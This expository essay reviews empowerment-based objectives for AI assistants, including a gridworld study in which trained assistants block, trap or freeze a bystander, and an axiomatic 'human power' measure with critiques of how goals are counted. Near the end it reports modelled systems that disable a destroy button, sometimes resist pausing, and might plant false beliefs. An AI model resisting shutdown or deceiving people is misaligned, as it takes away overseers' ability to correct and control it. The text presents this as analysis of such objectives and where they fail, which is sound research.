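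An assistant can use empowerment to help someone without knowing what they want. If boxes block three of four doors, moving them raises the person's empowerment whichever room they are heading for. But empowerment is a channel capacity, which is hard to calculate. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two ways to avoid calculating it directly. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) measured how widely the final states varied when the person acted at random. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a model to represent states in a way that makes empowerment easier to estimate.

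However, people can have an effect on the world without being able to get what they want. Suppose Ann faces sixteen unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably produces a different outcome. She has no idea which one to press, but her empowerment is 4 bits, the same as if the buttons were labelled. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore have no reason to label them.

### A bystander on a grid

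Du's and Myers's methods assist one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how such help affects someone else nearby. It simulates a user and a bystander on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. Each person walks towards a target square and gets a new target on reaching it. An assistant moves the boxes to help the user.

The researchers trained one version of the assistant to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another to infer the user's target and help the user reach it. The bystander's empowerment played no part in either version's training. Afterwards, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under each trained assistant with its level under an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained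 assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's target |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. One stood on the bystander's target square for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and blocked it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the version that inferred targets treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other version assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to prevent interference.

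The percentages also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so this counts as disempowerment, though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant. The choice of baseline affects the result here, as the choice of fallback does in Nash bargaining.

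The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets. The researchers note that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize", so choosing the weights is a problem even when everyone's control is measured in bits.

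With equal weights, every bit counts the same. If Ann can choose among 16 outcomes and Ben between 2, doubling either number adds 1 bit to the total, but many people would rather double Ben's.

### Power as the number of attainable goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham revise their 2025 proposal for an objective that favours people with little power. Their measure, inspired by Sen, depends on the goals a person could attain. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want, such as all the states in which Ann is in town. The system needs to model what people would do if they had each goal and how the world would respond, but it doesn't try to find out which goals they actually have.

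The first step is to score each goal by the person's chance of attaining it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The score, *C*, is 1 if the goal is already satisfied. Otherwise it is a discount factor times the average score one step later. If the discount factor is 0.9 a day and Ann is sure to reach town in two days, *C* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The person's power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ ∑ *C*^ζ,

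where the sum covers all the goals on the list. Someone who can choose any one of 16 goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The parameter ζ (zeta) must be more than 1, so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A goal with a chance of 1/2 then counts as 1/4 of a goal, so four such goals add no more than one certain one.

Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on whether people know what their actions will do. If Ann presses one of the sixteen unlabelled buttons at random, her chance of getting each outcome is 1/16. If those outcomes are the only goals counted, the sum is 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16, and her power is −4 bits. With labels, it would be 4 bits. The 2026 version requires the list to include a goal that the present state already satisfies, so no one's power can fall below zero.

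The next step combines everybody's power:

*P* = −log₂ ∑ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum covers all the people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the system favours those with less power. If ξ is 1 and everyone's goals are certain, each person adds 1 divided by their number of goals. With 16 goals for Ann and 2 for Ben, *P* is −log₂(1/16 + 1/2), or 0.83.

| | Ann's goals | Ben's goals | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
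| At first | 16 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Doubling Ann's goals | 32 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Doubling Ben's goals | 16 | 4 | 1.68 |

Doubling the number of goals Ben can attain raises the aggregate by 0.85, more than ten times as much as doubling Ann's. The formula gives even more weight to a person's last bit of choice. If Ann and Ben can each attain two goals and ξ is 1, reducing Ann to one goal lowers the aggregate however much Ben gains. With a third person who also has two goals, reducing Ann to one can raise the aggregate, for example if the other two each end up with five.

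### The axioms behind the formulas

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, as economists have done for rules that combine utilities.

| Quantity | Main requirements | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attaining a goal (*C*) | Only the probabilities of what may happen matter. The score is 1 for a satisfied goal and 0 for an unreachable one, and otherwise rises with the scores one step later. | The exact form. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest, a discounted probability. |
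| One person's power (*I*) | All goals count alike. An unreachable goal adds nothing. Shifting chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one adds power. Powers in unrelated parts of life add up. | ζ, above 1 |
| Everyone's power now (*P*) | All people count alike. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Moving power from a stronger to a weaker person is an improvement. | ξ, above 0 |
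| Long-term power (*L*) | Similar requirements across time and possible futures, with earlier power counting for more. | Discounting, and how much to avoid unequal periods and uncertainty |

Another axiom is that the ranking of options must stay the same if all goals are delayed equally. Such a delay multiplies every *C* by the same factor, and raising *C* to a power preserves the ranking when this happens. The logarithm is used because a person's power in unrelated parts of life must add up. If Ann can choose among four goals at work and three at home, she has twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 3.

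The long-term objective at time *t* is

*L* = −log₂ E[(∑ γ^(*u*−*t*) 2^(−η*P*ᵤ))^ρ],

where E is an average over possible futures, the sum runs over times *u* from *t* onwards, γ discounts later power, and *P*ᵤ is aggregate power at time *u*. A larger η (eta) makes the system prefer steady power, and a larger ρ (rho) makes it avoid uncertainty. The axioms also allow formulas that favour unequal periods or more uncertainty, and Heitzig and Potham exclude these by choice. They have the system pick actions with higher long-term power more often, but not always, because the measure will probably miss some important aspects of power.

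Treating people alike in this formula means comparing both their levels of power and their gains. The formula also assumes a fixed set of people. If Ben were no longer counted, the aggregate would rise from 0.83 to 4, so a designer would have to prevent the system from improving its score by ceasing to count someone. Heitzig and Potham expect large applications to raise problems about population and about who counts as human.

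### Eight kinds of coffee

Heitzig and Potham say their measure avoids the usual problems of combining utilities, such as arbitrary scales and utility monsters, because each goal's score has a natural range from 0 to 1. They are right about the scale for any one goal. A chance of 1/2 of getting into town means the same for Ann as for Ben, and we can't double Ben's chance without changing what would happen to him. The formula for *P* also prevents a powerful person from claiming everything, since their further gains count for less and less. But a person's power also depends on how many goals are on the list, and that number has no natural unit.

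Suppose Ben's two goals are to have a coffee and to go for a walk. The office machine makes eight kinds of coffee, and he can choose any of them. If the designer lists each kind as a separate goal, Ben has nine goals instead of two. His power rises from 1 bit to 3.17, and the aggregate rises from 0.83 to −log₂(1/16 + 1/9), or 2.53. The aggregate rises more than it would have if his goals had doubled, even though nothing in the office has changed. If the machine made twenty kinds, Ben would have 21 goals and count as more powerful than Ann, so the system would choose to double her goals rather than his.

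A finer list can also make Ben look weaker. If the machine picks the kind of coffee at random, he has a 1/8 chance of getting each kind. With ζ = 2, the eight kinds together count as only 1/8 of a goal, and the aggregate falls to 0.07. Neither result depends on whether Ben cares which coffee he gets.

If each of Ann's and Ben's goals were divided into eight goals they could choose among, both would gain 3 bits and the system would rank its options as before. But dividing some goals more finely than others can change the ranking, and nobody can observe whether "have a coffee" and "attend a job interview" are equally broad goals. The number of goals we list for Ben therefore has the same effect as the factor that the office assistant couldn't find for his utility.

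Under the axiom that all goals count alike, choosing this list amounts to making a comparison between people. A designer could drop the axiom and give each kind of coffee an eighth of the weight, but would then have to decide how much coffee matters relative to a job interview, which is the indexing problem again. Counting options to measure freedom has the same weakness, as the example of the crisps showed.

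Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure, and that someone could do this deliberately. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list of goals. But the result then depends on how finely the system's model of the world distinguishes states. If the model records which coffee Ben drinks but not which route he walks, coffee still counts for more. In 2025 they had rejected a similar idea, that each goal should be a single final state, partly because it would behave badly when someone refined the model.

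### Ignoring what people actually want

Heitzig and Potham leave out people's actual goals for several reasons. Goals change, observers can't reliably identify them from behaviour, and predictions of them are uncertain. A system that guessed wrong might close off the option somebody wanted. Listing possible goals requires only general information about what people might want, not data on each individual. The approach also avoids Sen's problem of adaptation. If Ann has stopped asking for rooms upstairs because she can't get there, reaching them still counts as a goal she can't attain.

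This measure works badly for people who care about one goal much more than the rest. Suppose one of Ann's 16 goals is to attend her interview, and she hardly cares about the other 15. If the system takes away the interview but gives her two new kinds of biscuit, she has 17 goals and her power rises from 4 bits to 4.09, which counts as an improvement under this measure.

It would also give Ben the quiet room. Suppose the room adds one goal for whoever gets it, an interview for Ann or a morning with the newspaper for Ben. The aggregate is 0.84 if Ann gets the room and 1.34 if Ben does, with ξ at 1. The interview might lead to a job that lets Ann do much more later, which the long-term objective would take into account. But even doubling her goals would bring the aggregate only to 0.91, and unlimited power for her only to 1. If the designer set ξ to 0.1, doubling Ann's goals would raise the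 aggregate more than giving Ben one extra goal. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham recommended setting ξ to at least 1 to protect people's last bit of power, while the 2026 axioms require only that it be positive.

The objective can also sacrifice reliability for variety. Heitzig and Potham show that their system would limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible. But with ζ at 2 and a choice precision of 3, the highest-scoring menu still has about 19 options, and the person picks the one they want only 53 per cent of the time. With five options they would succeed 83 per cent of the time, but the menu would score about 3.5 (5 × 0.83²) instead of 5.3 (19 × 0.53²). Someone who always wants the same thing would be better off with the shorter menu.

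Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system learns about people's goals and gives more weight to those they are more likely to have. This would help Ann if the system learned that she wanted the interview. But the system could again guess wrong, and it would again give little weight to goals that people had stopped pursuing because they seemed hopeless. If the weights reflected only how likely people were to have each goal, they would also leave out how much the goal mattered.

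### Evidence from simple models

The mathematical results on how such a system would behave are encouraging in some respects. In one model, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1 per cent. Under these assumptions, the system asks for confirmation once before acting, which raises the chance of the right result, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. In another model, the system makes binding promises about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

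In a third, more worrying model, a person has one button that pauses the system and another that destroys it. The system usually keeps the pause button working, unless it predicts that the person will pause it too often or estimates that its help is too valuable to interrupt. But it usually disables the destroy button, because the person would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham also think such a system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain their goals.

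They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power as the formula measures it. That defence depends on the formula measuring power accurately. If a designer listed too many of the goals that people can attain with the system's help, the system would overestimate what people would lose without it, and would have more reason to resist being switched off.

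All four formal results about behaviour, including the one on menus, concern a single person. Heitzig and Potham discuss dividing resources between two people only informally. They expect the system to give equal shares unless extra resources increase power at a sharply rising rate, in which case it might give everything to one person. The 2025 version includes a gridworld experiment, but the 2026 paper tests nothing on real people and leaves empirical work to a companion paper. Yang and colleagues' experiments include a second person, but they use the information-based measure and simulated people on a small grid. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with human subjects in large, safety-critical settings, and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.
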